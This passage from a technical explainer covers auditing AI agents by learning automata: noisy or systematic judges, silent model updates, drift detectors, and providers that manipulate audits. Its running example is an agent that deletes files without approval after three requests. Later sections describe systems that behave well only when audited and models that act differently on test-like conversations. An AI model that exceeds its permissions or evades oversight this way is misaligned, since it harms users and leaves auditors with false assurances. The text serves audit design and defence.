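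Suppose the judge makes one mistake. In the conversation *ara*, the agent correctly deletes a file after the second message and does nothing after the third. The judge notices the missing file and records a yes for *ara*, although the agent deleted nothing in response to the last message.

The row for *ara* was 0 1 in the table that L* had built after eleven queries. It now becomes 1 1, which matches no upper row, so L* moves *ara* to the upper part, sends three more queries to find out where its transitions lead, and adds a fourth state to the hypothesis. In this false state, the agent has just deleted a file in response to an approval and will delete another on request. If a system has 20 message types and the table has ten columns, one false state can add 200 entries.

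A counterexample doesn't correct the error. The teacher may return *ara* itself, because the hypothesis and the agent disagree on it. But the table already contains *ara*, its prefixes and the wrong answer, so L* builds the same hypothesis again.

### Malicious membership queries

Angluin and colleagues took up the problem of unreliable answers after an attempt to use queries to recognise handwritten digits failed. The learning algorithm repeatedly queried people about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were very inconsistent. In Angluin and colleagues' model of malicious membership queries, an adversary chooses a finite set of inputs that get wrong answers, and repeating a query gets the same wrong answer. Equivalence queries are still answered correctly.

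Their method, LearnAnyway, wraps around an ordinary learner such as L*.

1. Keep a permanent list of counterexamples with their correct answers.
2. Before each membership query, look the input up in this list, and ask only if it isn't there.
3. When a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer to a membership query, throw away everything except the list and start the learner again.

Every restart permanently removes one wrong answer, so the number of restarts can't exceed the number of wrong answers. With the single error on *ara*, the second run succeeds. Each run also has to end, because a finite list of wrong answers turns one regular language into another, whose automaton is larger by a limited amount. If the learner meets no contradiction, it eventually learns and submits this distorted language, and the counterexample then has to be a string that was answered wrongly.

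Angluin and colleagues prove that the total time is polynomial, and that the approach works for any class of behaviours that can absorb a finite list of exceptions in this way. The approach works only if the counterexamples are correct. An auditor who searches for counterexamples with random tests usually uses the same judge for them, so a mistaken yes can enter the permanent list of exceptions. A more careful judge, perhaps a person who reads the whole transcript, should check every apparent counterexample before it is added.

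### CAPAL and the probabilistic teacher

A language model answering the queries can also give stable wrong answers. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) describe a rule to a model in words, such as "binary numbers that are multiples of three", and ask whether particular strings satisfy it. They put each question to GPT-4o-mini 30 times, and for several numbers it was wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote on those numbers gives the wrong answer. They call this kind of answerer a probabilistic minimally adequate teacher, meaning one whose answers to membership queries may be wrong but whose answers to equivalence queries are always right.

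To decide whether two histories lead to the same state, their algorithm, CAPAL, compares the answers over a whole set of continuations and counts the disagreements. If each answer is wrong with probability η, the answers for two histories that lead to the same state still differ whenever exactly one is wrong. This happens with probability 2η(1 − η), or 18% for an error rate of 10%. CAPAL treats the histories as different only if the disagreement rate exceeds this probability by a margin that allows for chance. When a counterexample arrives, CAPAL gives it priority over the membership answers and corrects the state that the counterexample reaches.

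The test is poor at detecting the kind of difference that matters in the approval example. A fresh conversation and one with a single refused request differ on only three of the 63 continuations with at most five messages (*rr*, *rrr* and *rrrrr*). With a 10% error rate, we would expect about 11 disagreements if the states are the same and 13 if they are different, so chance easily hides the difference. CAPAL would merge the two histories until it received a counterexample, as L* did.

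CAPAL therefore needs the equivalence oracle even more than L* does, and the proof that it ends with the right automaton assumes a perfect oracle. Chen and colleagues also tried an oracle that missed a counterexample up to 10% of the time. CAPAL still learned the right automaton in about 80% to 95% of runs, and asking the oracle up to four times before accepting a hypothesis raised that rate to close to 100%. But repeated attempts help that much only if they fail independently. If an auditor's tests never include three requests in a row, all four attempts will miss the approval agent's flaw.

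In the main experiment, GPT-4o answered membership queries about rules with known automata. The table shows the share of automata each learner recovered exactly.

| How the model answered | Wrong answers | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| After reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| After reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
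| After reasoning, with similar solved cases | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| By writing a program once | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

CAPAL did best in four of the five rows. The collection contains 200 automata, but all the success rates are multiples of 1/28, which suggests this comparison covered only 28 of them. The lead of 82% over 71% would then be a difference of three automata. Improving the answers made a larger difference than improving the learner. With the program, plain L* did about as well as CAPAL did with reasoning and a second check.

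### Whose error is it?

These results don't carry over directly to an audit, because CAPAL learns a rule that exists outside the model. If GPT-4o-mini keeps answering that 21 is not a multiple of three, CAPAL has to correct for the error, whereas an auditor studying how GPT-4o-mini classifies numbers would report that answer as a finding. Likewise, if the approval agent deletes a file after *rrr* in every run, the answer "yes" is correct, even if it looks strange beside the other answers. If an auditor ran CAPAL on the agent with the error rate set at 10%, CAPAL could treat that answer as an error, and the audit would miss the behaviour it was meant to find.

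The persistent error in an audit comes mostly from the judge. The model that judged the cases in *Who Tests the Testers?* was 91.5% accurate. At that rate, it would have about a 91% chance of misjudging at least one of 27 transcripts. If the mistakes are independent from run to run, the auditor can allow for them in the vote. A judge with a 10% error rate in both directions makes a true deletion rate of 20% look like 26%, so the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.24 and the number of repetitions rises from 35 to 55. If the judge misreads a certain kind of transcript every time, more runs of the agent won't help, and the auditor needs a different judge, at least for a sample.

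The last row of the table suggests using a short program to compare the folder before and after each message. This detects deletions far more reliably than having a model read a transcript, but the program's remaining mistakes will be systematic, and L* handles systematic mistakes badly.

### Random noise and structured noise

In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2024), Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on randomly generated automata with 20 to 60 states. They distorted each automaton's answers, and repeating a query returned the same distorted answer. They then ran Kearns and Vazirani's tree-based version of the algorithm, with random tests in place of equivalence queries, and measured whether the learned automaton was closer to the original than the distorted answers were.

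In the simplest case, they flipped a small share of answers at random.

| Answers flipped | Learned automaton wrong on |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

At noise levels below about 0.25%, the algorithm removed most of the noise. Above that, the learned automaton was wrong more often than the answers it had learned from, and at 1% it was wrong more than twelve times as often. Noise also added false states. In a related experiment, the learned automata had 67 states on average with 0.1% of answers flipped and 183 with 1%. These thresholds apply to fairly large automata and sequences of about 100 symbols, so a small audit might tolerate more noise. Still, an error rate of several per cent in a judge is far above the range in which the algorithm corrected mistakes by itself.

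The algorithm didn't filter out structured noise at any level, even when it affected only about one sequence in 4,000. In these tests, each symbol raised, lowered or didn't change a running count, and the distorted system also accepted any sequence whose count ended at zero or below. The learned automata were closer to the distorted system than to the original. Ye and colleagues explain the difference from random noise by proving that random flips almost surely produce a language that no computer program can list. A learner that builds finite automata can't reproduce such a language, but it can approximate a counting rule.

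A judge that makes systematic errors adds structured noise to the answers. Suppose the judge is a program that records a yes whenever any file is missing at the end of the conversation. L* will then learn a four-state automaton in which the agent deletes a file in response to every message after its first deletion. This automaton fits every answer, so to catch the error an auditor would have to notice that the described behaviour is absurd, or read a few transcripts.

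The same tendency partly helps in finding hidden flaws. The approval agent's flaw follows a simple pattern, so L* doesn't discard it as noise once a query has exposed it. Irregular misbehaviour is more likely to be discarded. In another experiment, the original automaton rejected every sequence that began with three particular symbols, and the distorted system accepted about half of those sequences at random. Ye and colleagues found that the learned automata were somewhat closer to one that rejects all of those sequences than to one that accepts them all. The algorithm had partly erased the misbehaviour, which they count as a success because they wanted to recover the original specification.

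An auditor needs to keep the erratic answers that smoothing would remove. If an agent deletes files erratically after a certain opening, an automaton that leaves out the deletions is misleading. However the auditor smooths the record, the report should list every answer that the final automaton contradicts, and the auditor should run those conversations again. A deletion counts as a finding if it happens again or if checking the folder confirms it, even if no automaton of reasonable size predicts it.

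### Replies that are neither yes nor no

A judge that must answer yes or no has to guess when it is unsure, and some of those guesses will be wrong. *L*LM* describes a language model that would conclude it was unsure and then make up an answer anyway. Learning improved when the model could reply "unsure". L* cannot use that reply, but a learner that works directly with the version space can ignore it and ask another question. In those experiments, such a learner did at least as well as L*.

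Angluin and colleagues show that wrong answers can be much worse for a learner than missing ones. In one example, the learner must find which four of 20 items belong to a target. If the teacher may decline to answer up to four times but every other answer is reliable, the learner needs at most 36 queries. If the teacher may instead give up to four wrong answers, it can say no to all 20 items, and the learner may need 4,844 queries.

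Missing answers can also increase the number of queries a learner needs. Suppose ten yes-or-no answers together identify one of 1,024 groups of eleven items, and the target contains a single item from that group. With full answers, the learner needs 20 queries. If the teacher withholds the ten answers that identify the group, the learner may need 11,263. Randomly missing answers do less harm. For monotone rules such as "delete if an administrator cites a ticket", Angluin and Slonim's *Randomly Fallible Teachers* gives a method that still identifies the rule efficiently when half the answers are missing.

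In newer work, Stan and colleagues describe a teacher, IdMAT, that can add if-then facts when it answers "don't know" to a membership query. It can also reject a hypothesis that breaks one of these facts. For example, an auditor may be unsure whether moving a file to the recycle bin counts as deletion, but must decide the same way in every conversation. So if *rrr* counts as a yes, then *arrrr* does too, and vice versa.

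Their algorithm, LIndA, leaves the unclear entries of the observation table blank. It gives the table and the if-then facts to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. If the solver can fill the blanks so that the table yields an automaton, LIndA submits that automaton to the teacher. If not, the solver identifies conditions that clash, and LIndA uses them to choose new rows. Stan and colleagues tested this on 28 models of systems such as network protocols, where the task was to prove that a system of any size never reaches a forbidden state. LIndA solved 23, but only 17 could be solved when the teacher had to answer no in every unclear case, and 18 when it had to answer yes. One reason is that giving the same answer in every unclear case can produce a target that no finite automaton describes, even when other answers would avoid this.

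A safety proof can use any automaton that fits the clear answers, but in an audit that freedom can hide behavior that may break the rule. If the agent moves files to the recycle bin after every third unapproved request, and the judge marks all those cases as unclear, the solver can count them as no and return the intended policy. An auditor can guard against this by checking the rule twice, once with every unclear case counted as a yes and once with every one counted as a no. If the agent passes both times or fails both times, the ambiguity doesn't affect the verdict. If the results differ, the verdict depends on what "delete" means, and whoever wrote the rule has to decide that.

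## What if the system changes during or after the audit?

Suppose the developer fixes the approval agent during an audit. The auditor has received correct answers to the first 20 of the 27 queries that L* needs, including the deletion after *rrr*. The new version, which follows the intended policy, answers the remaining seven. Two of its answers differ from what the old version would have given, because *arrrr* and *rrrrrr* no longer lead to a deletion.

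The completed table is closed and consistent, so L* builds a four-state model from it. This model doesn't match the behavior of any version of the agent. In the model, the agent gives in at the third unapproved request in a fresh conversation, but after it has deleted a file, it gives in only at the fourth.

| Conversation | Old version deletes at the end | New version deletes at the end | Model predicts a deletion |
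|---|---|---|---|
| *rrr* | yes | no | yes |
| *arrrr* | yes | no | no |
| *arrrrr* | no | no | yes |

A counterexample doesn't remove the wrong answer from the table, just as it doesn't when a transcript was misjudged. Rereading a misjudged transcript can reveal the mistake, but when the answer is wrong because the system changed, rereading the transcript would only confirm that the agent deleted the file.

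Answers can go out of date because earlier queries had a lasting effect on the agent, the provider changed something without saying so, or the developer acted on the audit's findings.

### Agents that can't start afresh

L* has to start every query from the system's initial state, but an agent that remembers earlier conversations may never return to that state. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, found a way to learn without a reset by using a homing sequence. Every finite automaton has one, and for an agent it would be a series of messages chosen so that the responses reveal which state the agent has ended up in.

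For the approval agent, two requests in a row are enough, provided the auditor records the response to each.

| Responses to the two requests | State the agent is now in |
|---|---|
| refuses, refuses | the next request will succeed |
| refuses, deletes | no refusals counted |
| deletes, refuses | one refusal counted |

The responses to the homing sequence identify the agent's current state, but the sequence doesn't return the agent to a chosen state. Rivest and Schapire therefore run several copies of L*, one for each pattern of responses. The auditor sends the homing sequence, makes the next query required by the copy for the observed pattern, treating the current state as that copy's starting point, and then repeats the process. An agent with *n* states can produce at most *n* patterns, so one copy must finish within *n* times the number of queries L* would normally need.

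An auditor usually won't know a homing sequence in advance. The auditor starts with an empty one and assumes it works until two identical queries after the same pattern of responses get different answers. The pattern must then cover two different states, so the auditor adds the query to the end of the homing sequence and starts again. This happens at most *n* − 1 times. In Easwaran's account, the total number of messages grows roughly as *n*^6 when counterexamples are short, or *n*^5 if the auditor chooses each message of the homing sequence based on the previous response. For ten states, *n*^6 is a million. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's memory and files before each query will usually take less work, if the provider allows it.

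The method also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other. Suppose one message permanently forbids the agent from deleting anything. Once the auditor has sent it, no further query can show how the agent behaved before. An agent that keeps adding to its memory may never return to an earlier state.

Rivest and Schapire's method still needs somebody to supply counterexamples. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* removes that requirement for automata in which a random series of messages soon visits every state. This excludes automata with a state hidden behind a long password. *hW-inference of non Resettable State Machines* (Halm, 2021) shows that hW-inference, another method that works without resets, may never finish. It also proves that a modified version does finish if given a homing sequence.

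### How often do providers change a model silently?

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months, requesting a single token and the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because of other customers' requests, so the team compared averages over successive 24-hour windows. They reported a change only if the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

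They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one during a two-week audit is

1 − e^(−0.86 × 14/365) ≈ 3%.

The chance of a change during the audit is about 8% for Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate. The team detected no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI, which is compatible with a chance of up to about 1.7%. At the average rate, there is a 58% chance of a change in the year after an audit, so the report is more likely to go out of date after publication than during the audit.

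These estimates could be too high or too low. The detector can't tell a new model from new hardware, and one suspected change was probably just a superficial difference in how text is split into tokens. But the strict threshold also leaves out small changes. Nobody has confirmed the 37 cases. When the team asked about some of them, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

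*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests a higher rate. It checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, equivalent to about 9% of endpoints in two weeks. The method required four stable days on each side of a change, so it couldn't count changes near the beginning or end of the period. The provider's public changelog directly corroborated one of the eight, in which requests for one Mistral model began going to a different one.

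A change may also affect only some requests. The same paper cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. An auditor at that time would have received answers from two different systems on the same day. Asking the provider might not have helped. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that an endpoint's behaviour can vary while the provider considers it to be serving the same model.

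### What cheap detectors can miss

Tracking log-probabilities costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices and can detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints the first team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

The 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token. The auditor sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to its minimum. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, but a border input can produce either of the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. To find border inputs, the auditor sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies vary. The researchers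 found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints. The search failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which contained the first token.

Both detectors check only the start of a reply to a meaningless prompt, so they would miss, for example, a change in the length of replies. They also monitor only the model, while the audit may cover a larger system. If the developer fixed the approval agent by adding a program that blocks unapproved deletions, the model's first token would stay the same. Monitoring should therefore include the agent itself, with its instructions and tools. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) monitors endpoints with ordinary natural-language prompts, which is closer to how people use them.

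These methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show whether it was running the advertised model to begin with. For models whose parameters are public, the auditor can compare the endpoint with a trusted local copy. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the endpoint once and to the local copy many times. They score every response by how high its tokens stand in the local model's list of likely next tokens, then note where the endpoint's response ranks among the local ones. If both run the same model, these ranks are spread evenly over many prompts, so bunched ranks mean the models differ. The test works with ordinary user questions, but nobody outside the company can run it on a closed model.

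Zhu and colleagues keep the sampling settings identical on both sides. But honest providers may serve the same model in different ways, which a strict test could wrongly flag as a substitution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such differences. It met their standard for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints and needed a few hundred requests to detect a provider that used another model for 10% of its answers.

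None of these tests shows whether a change matters for safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) proposed a more direct measure. Kaplan asks a model questions about topics such as gaining resources or accepting shutdown, and compares the share of acceptable answers before and after a change. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model to measure how much the score varies by chance. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the method could reliably detect a shift in self-interest of about 3 percentage points in a model that reasons before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points in models that don't. For compliance with harmful requests, measured with 35 questions, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures requires four times as many questions.

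Kaplan also found that the result can depend on a single setting. After one model was trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful, its score for self-interest fell by 30.4 points with reasoning switched off, but by only 1.2 points, which was within the noise, with reasoning switched on. An auditor who monitors only the default setting could miss a change that affects customers who turn reasoning off to save money. General questions would also be unlikely to show that an agent now gives in at the third request.

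### Repeating old queries as sentinels

An auditor can run more specific tests by repeating a few of the audit's earlier queries at regular intervals, choosing ones whose answers matter to the model being built. For the approval agent, *ar*, *rr* and *rrr* would check that approval still works, that two requests still aren't enough and that the flaw is still there. Repeating all three after every ten queries adds 30% to the number of queries. If an answer changes, the auditor knows that the update happened since the last check and can treat the answers from that interval as suspect.

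The repeated queries have to reach the system. Software for learning automata usually stores answers to avoid sending the same query twice, so it would keep returning the old answer to *rrr* after the fix.

If replies vary, one repeat may not be enough. Suppose the agent always used to delete a file after *rrr* and now does so half the time. Five repeats have a 97% chance of producing at least one refusal. For gradual shifts across many prompts, *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting method like the one for adaptive audits. The test compares the certified version's replies with the current version's on a score such as toxicity, and the auditor can set a tolerance for small changes. In experiments with models whose safety training had been deliberately damaged, the test needed hundreds of prompts. The auditor should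 collect the baseline replies while the certified version is still running.

Sentinels can't detect a change that doesn't affect them, such as a new trigger. The auditor can reduce this risk by working faster, for instance with a table-based learner. At the average rate above, shortening a two-week audit to one day lowers the chance of a change from about 3% to 0.2%. Before reporting, the auditor can also repeat every query behind the final model in a single session, which takes 27 conversations for the approval agent.

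### Updates caused by the audit

A developer who receives the counterexample *rrr* will probably try to fix the behavior it reveals, perhaps by training the agent on that conversation. The fix changes the agent, so the auditor's model of it is then out of date. If the auditor still needs the old version, the simplest solution is for the developer to keep it available until the audit ends.

*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* models this cycle with the developer as the learner. Each release is a hypothesis about the behaviour users want. When a release fails, a user or auditor reports a counterexample. The developer then issues a new release, and the cycle repeats until nobody reports a counterexample.

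The number of releases needed depends on which failures people report. Suppose that, as in Angluin's example of the secret string, a correct system accepts exactly one input, and every release also accepts exactly one. A wrong release then fails on two inputs, the one it accepts and the one it should accept. A hostile critic who always reports the first can force the developer to try nearly every input. A critic who picks one of the two at random reveals the correct input half the time, so the developer needs only a few releases on average.

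The paper generalises the second case to symmetric critics, who would choose the same counterexample if the release and the correct behaviour were swapped. An auditor who works through a fixed list of tests and reports the first failure is a symmetric critic, and so is one who draws tests at random from a fixed distribution.

If two candidate behaviours disagree on an input, no remaining candidate can agree with both on that input, so at most one of the two can agree with more than half of the candidates there. Symmetry helps because the critic treats the two behaviours alike, which gives a developer who chooses releases by a suitable random rule at least an even chance of eliminating half the candidates each time. With 1,024 candidates, ten halvings are enough, so the expected number of releases is at most about 20.

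The main theorem replaces the number of candidates with the Littlestone dimension, *d*, which is the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every path of answers fits some candidate. It is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates and can be much smaller. In the example with one yes, *d* is 1 regardless of the number of inputs. The best developer needs, on average, at most a number of releases proportional to *d* against any symmetric critic, and some symmetric critics make that many necessary.

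Users often report that a response is wrong without saying what would have been right. If there are *k* possible responses, this raises the expected number of releases to at most the order of *dk* log *k*, and some problems require that many. An auditor can therefore save the developer work by stating the correct response as well as the failure. With only two possible responses, stating the correct one makes no difference, because ruling out one leaves the other.

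These theorems describe what the best developer could achieve, and an actual developer may do much worse. Suppose each fix covers only the reported conversation, so an agent that gave in at the third request now gives in at the fourth, then at the fifth, and so on up to the nineteenth. An auditor who always reports the shortest failure would have to report 17 failures. A developer who concluded from *rrr* that no number of requests should count as approval would need only one fix. The auditor can check which kind of fix the developer has made by reporting *rrr* but holding back *arrrr* and longer runs of requests as tests.

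The theorems also require a finite set of candidates and a developer who knows how the critic chooses counterexamples. With infinitely many candidates, the expected number of releases may be unbounded even when *d* is 1. The theorems also require every new candidate to fit all earlier counterexamples, but further training can bring back an old fault, so each release should be tested on every counterexample found so far.

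### Repairing an outdated model

After an update, many of the old answers may still be correct. The method in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) keeps them in an observation tree, separate from the learner's table. Each branch records a sequence of messages and the response to each. When the learner asks a query, a program called the Reviser looks for the answer in the tree and contacts the system only if it isn't there. If a new observation contradicts the tree, the Reviser removes the conflicting branch and restarts the learner, which rebuilds its model from the stored answers without querying the system for them again.

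In the approval example, suppose the auditor repeats *rrr* after the first 20 queries and the fixed agent refuses. The auditor then discards the old answer to *rrr* and the answers to the four longer conversations that begin with it. The auditor keeps the other 15 answers, which are all still correct.

Ferreira and colleagues offer two rules for resolving conflicts, which are to keep the most recent response if the system has changed or the most frequent one if the noise is random. Neither rule removes an outdated answer until a new observation contradicts it. If the auditor had, before the update, recorded the deletion after *arrrr*, repeating *rrr* would leave that answer in the tree, and the next model could again combine two versions of the system. After a confirmed update, the auditor should mark all earlier answers as provisional, even those that no test has contradicted.

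In simulations of 36 real systems with noisy communication, the framework learned the correct model in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the usual approach of repeating queries and taking a vote. Ferreira and colleagues left a test on changing systems to future work, so these figures don't measure how well the framework handles updates.

Adaptive learning methods also reuse an earlier model, but check which parts still apply. The most useful part of the old model is often its list of distinguishing continuations. For the approval agent, the auditor can start with the histories ε, *a*, *r* and *ar* and the continuations ε, *r* and *rr*, and refill the table with 19 queries to the new version. If the flaw is still there, the table shows it without a new search for counterexamples. If the agent now gives in at the fourth request, L* finds that too, because the 19 queries include *rrrr*.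 They would miss a flaw that has moved to the fifth request.

### When the target never stands still

Restarting makes sense after an occasional update, but some systems change a little all the time. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) studies a learner that receives random examples of a gradually changing target. The drift rate is the probability that a random input's correct answer changes from one example to the next. The learner keeps choosing a hypothesis that disagrees with as few recent examples as possible.

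Old examples reduce the effect of chance but may be out of date. Let *d* now stand for the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. A learner needs roughly *d*/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. While it collects them, a target with drift rate Δ can change on up to a fraction Δ*d*/ε of inputs. This fraction stays below ε only if Δ is below about ε²/*d*. Helmbold and Long prove that, for two standard classes, no algorithm can tolerate drift more than a constant factor faster than this, even with unlimited computing power. Their efficient method, which works for a broad range of classes, tolerates rates on the order of ε²/(*d*² ln(1/ε)).

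With *d* = 10 and a target error of 1%, the system's answers can change on at most about one input in 100,000 per example, ignoring the constant. Halving the error requires drift four times as slow. An auditor can't slow the drift, but can collect examples faster so that less drift occurs between them. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples per day.

The theory concerns random examples, so an auditor who chooses queries may do better. It also averages error over inputs, so a tracker could stay within its permitted error while missing an update that introduces the approval agent's flaw, as could happen with random testing. An auditor who needs to know about unapproved deletions still has to keep sending *rrr*.

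## What if the answers are given with the audit in mind?

A provider can't break Angluin's guarantees just by choosing awkward answers. The adversary in the proof about the secret string answered without having settled on a string, and Angluin's bounds hold against such an adversary because they cover the worst possible target. If every answer and counterexample fits some automaton with *n* states, L* recovers that automaton within the usual number of queries, even if the provider made up the behaviour along the way. The auditor's model is then correct as long as the system keeps behaving like that automaton.

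The guarantees fail when the system follows one rule in the audit and another in use. Suppose the provider recognises the auditor's account and connects it to a version of the approval agent that follows the intended policy, while customers get a version that gives in at the third request. L* proposes the intended policy after 11 queries, and no further test on that account will produce a counterexample. The auditor has learned the audited version exactly but has no information about the version customers use. Repeating old queries can reveal an unannounced update, but it doesn't help in this case because the audited version never changes.

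A provider may create this split on purpose. It may also arise without the provider intending it, if the model responds differently to conversations that look like tests.

### How much freedom do the answers leave?

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies a provider who answers honestly during the audit and switches to another model afterwards. The new model must repeat every answer the auditor received, since otherwise the auditor could expose the switch by asking again. It must also belong to the hypothesis class. The provider can therefore choose any model in the version space, so the auditor needs to know how much the audited property varies within it. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if the auditor's estimate is within a chosen error ε of the property's value for every model in the version space.

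In the approval example, the auditor's hypothesis after 11 queries is the intended policy, which has three states. The four-state agent that gives in at the third request fits the same 11 answers, so the provider could pass the audit with the three-state agent and sell the four-state one without contradicting its answers. After all 27 queries, every other automaton that fits the answers needs more than four states. If the auditor can justify a limit of four states, only one automaton fits, and the provider can't sell a different one without contradicting its answers.

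Yan and Zhang apply the idea to demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone in the second group, so the gap equals the first group's approval rate. The first group has eight possible applicants. The auditor picks four at random, and the model approves two, which gives an estimate of 50%. That estimate may be exactly right, but if the provider can choose a model that treats each applicant independently, the answers don't restrict the other four decisions. The gap could range from 25%, if the model approves none of those four, to 75%, if it approves all of them.

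A larger sample has the same weakness. With 20,000 possible applicants, 10,000 random queries estimate the gap to within about a percentage point, but the provider can still choose any gap within a range of 50 points.

Suppose the auditor knows that the model approves everyone in the first group whose income is above some cut-off. Eight applicants in order of income allow nine possible cut-offs, and each query in the middle of the remaining range rules out about half of those left. After three queries, at most two cut-offs remain. They differ on a single applicant, so the gap can vary by only 12.5 points. This is a narrower range than four random queries leave when the hypothesis class is unrestricted.

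Yan and Zhang's general method keeps the version space and treats the audit as a game. The auditor picks an input, and an adversary picks the answer that leaves the auditor needing the most further queries, provided some member of the class would give it. The auditor stops once the property varies by no more than 2ε across the version space and reports the midpoint. No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case. But finding the best next query, even approximately, is computationally intractable under a standard assumption about hard problems. Yan and Zhang also give a randomised method that needs nearly as few queries, but it has to train many models from the provider's class.

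### Models that can fit any answers

That approach depends on a hypothesis class small enough for one answer to reveal something about others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove what happens when the class contains every possible set of decisions. The gap can range from −1 to 1, and after the audit it can still vary by

2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried).

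This formula includes neither the answers nor the identities of the applicants. Godinot and colleagues call the theorem "No need to aim" because no way of choosing applicants beats random sampling. The auditor can still decide how many to draw from each group. With groups of 300 and 700 and 100 queries, spreading the queries evenly leaves a range of 1.8. Using them all on the smaller group reduces it to 1.67, which is still far too wide to be useful. An auditor who knows nothing about the provider's hypothesis class is in the same position, since any set of decisions is then possible.

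A limit on what the model can memorise would help the auditor. Godinot and colleagues consider a model that stores decisions for a fixed number of applicants and rejects everyone else. If it can store decisions for only 30 of the 1,000 applicants, the gap can vary by at most 0.14 even before the first query. Once it can store as many approvals as there are unqueried applicants in the larger group, the limit no longer restricts the provider.

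In experiments on three tables of personal data, the auditor queried 10% of the cases at random. Linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger tables, but the most flexible models left a range of almost 2 on two of the three. Godinot and colleagues conclude that no method can audit the large models now in production more efficiently than random sampling. They tested only fairly small classifiers, but their proof extends to any class of models that can match arbitrary answers on the audited inputs and come close to favouring either group elsewhere. Language models with billions of parameters can probably do both.

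Random sampling is still useful despite the theorem. It measures the gap at the time of the audit, and auditors can detect a later change by taking a fresh sample, as long as the provider answers honestly both times.

### A second set of answers for the auditor

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) drops that last condition. In its setting, the provider serves one model to its users while giving the auditor altered answers. The provider can prepare because regulators usually have to announce an audit.

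The auditor can check the answers against prior knowledge, meaning the set of models that would be plausible for the task. This works only if the knowledge is private, so a public benchmark gives the auditor no protection. At least one plausible model must be fair, or the auditor could condemn the provider without an audit. A provider who knows the set can therefore pick a fair model from it and answer as that model would.

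Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor keep a private set of cases whose correct outcomes it already knows. Suppose the auditor has 100 such cases and tolerates ten mistakes, and the provider's true model makes five. If the provider falsifies 12 correct answers, the auditor counts 17 mistakes and rejects the record. If it falsifies four, the auditor counts nine and does not detect the change. With a stricter limit, the auditor would catch smaller changes but could also reject the record of an honest provider whose model is merely inaccurate.

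The chance of detection depends on how many wrong answers the provider must give to look fair, compared with how many the auditor tolerates. If the auditor's correct outcomes are already almost fair, the provider can hide its bias with answers that look accurate. If looking fair requires nearly as many wrong answers as the auditor tolerates, the auditor will almost certainly notice.

Correct outcomes are much less useful for checking a safety rule. The auditor of the approval agent already knows that the agent should refuse after *rrr*, and a false answer would show it refusing. Falsifying the answers in a fairness audit usually makes them less accurate, but here it makes them look better. The auditor needs evidence of what the agent actually does, such as an incident report or a conversation held through a customer's account.

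### Hiding which answers count

Providers can also react to an auditor's questions without altering their answers directly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements, and Meta did not have to check advertisements systematically.

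A provider can sometimes pass a fairness audit by changing very few answers. To hide an excess gap of *g*, it has to change at least *g* times the number of audited people in the smaller group. With 400 queries divided equally between two groups and an excess gap of one percentage point, the minimum is two answers.

The oblivious audit is designed to stop the provider from concentrating on the audited cases. It has three steps.

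1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
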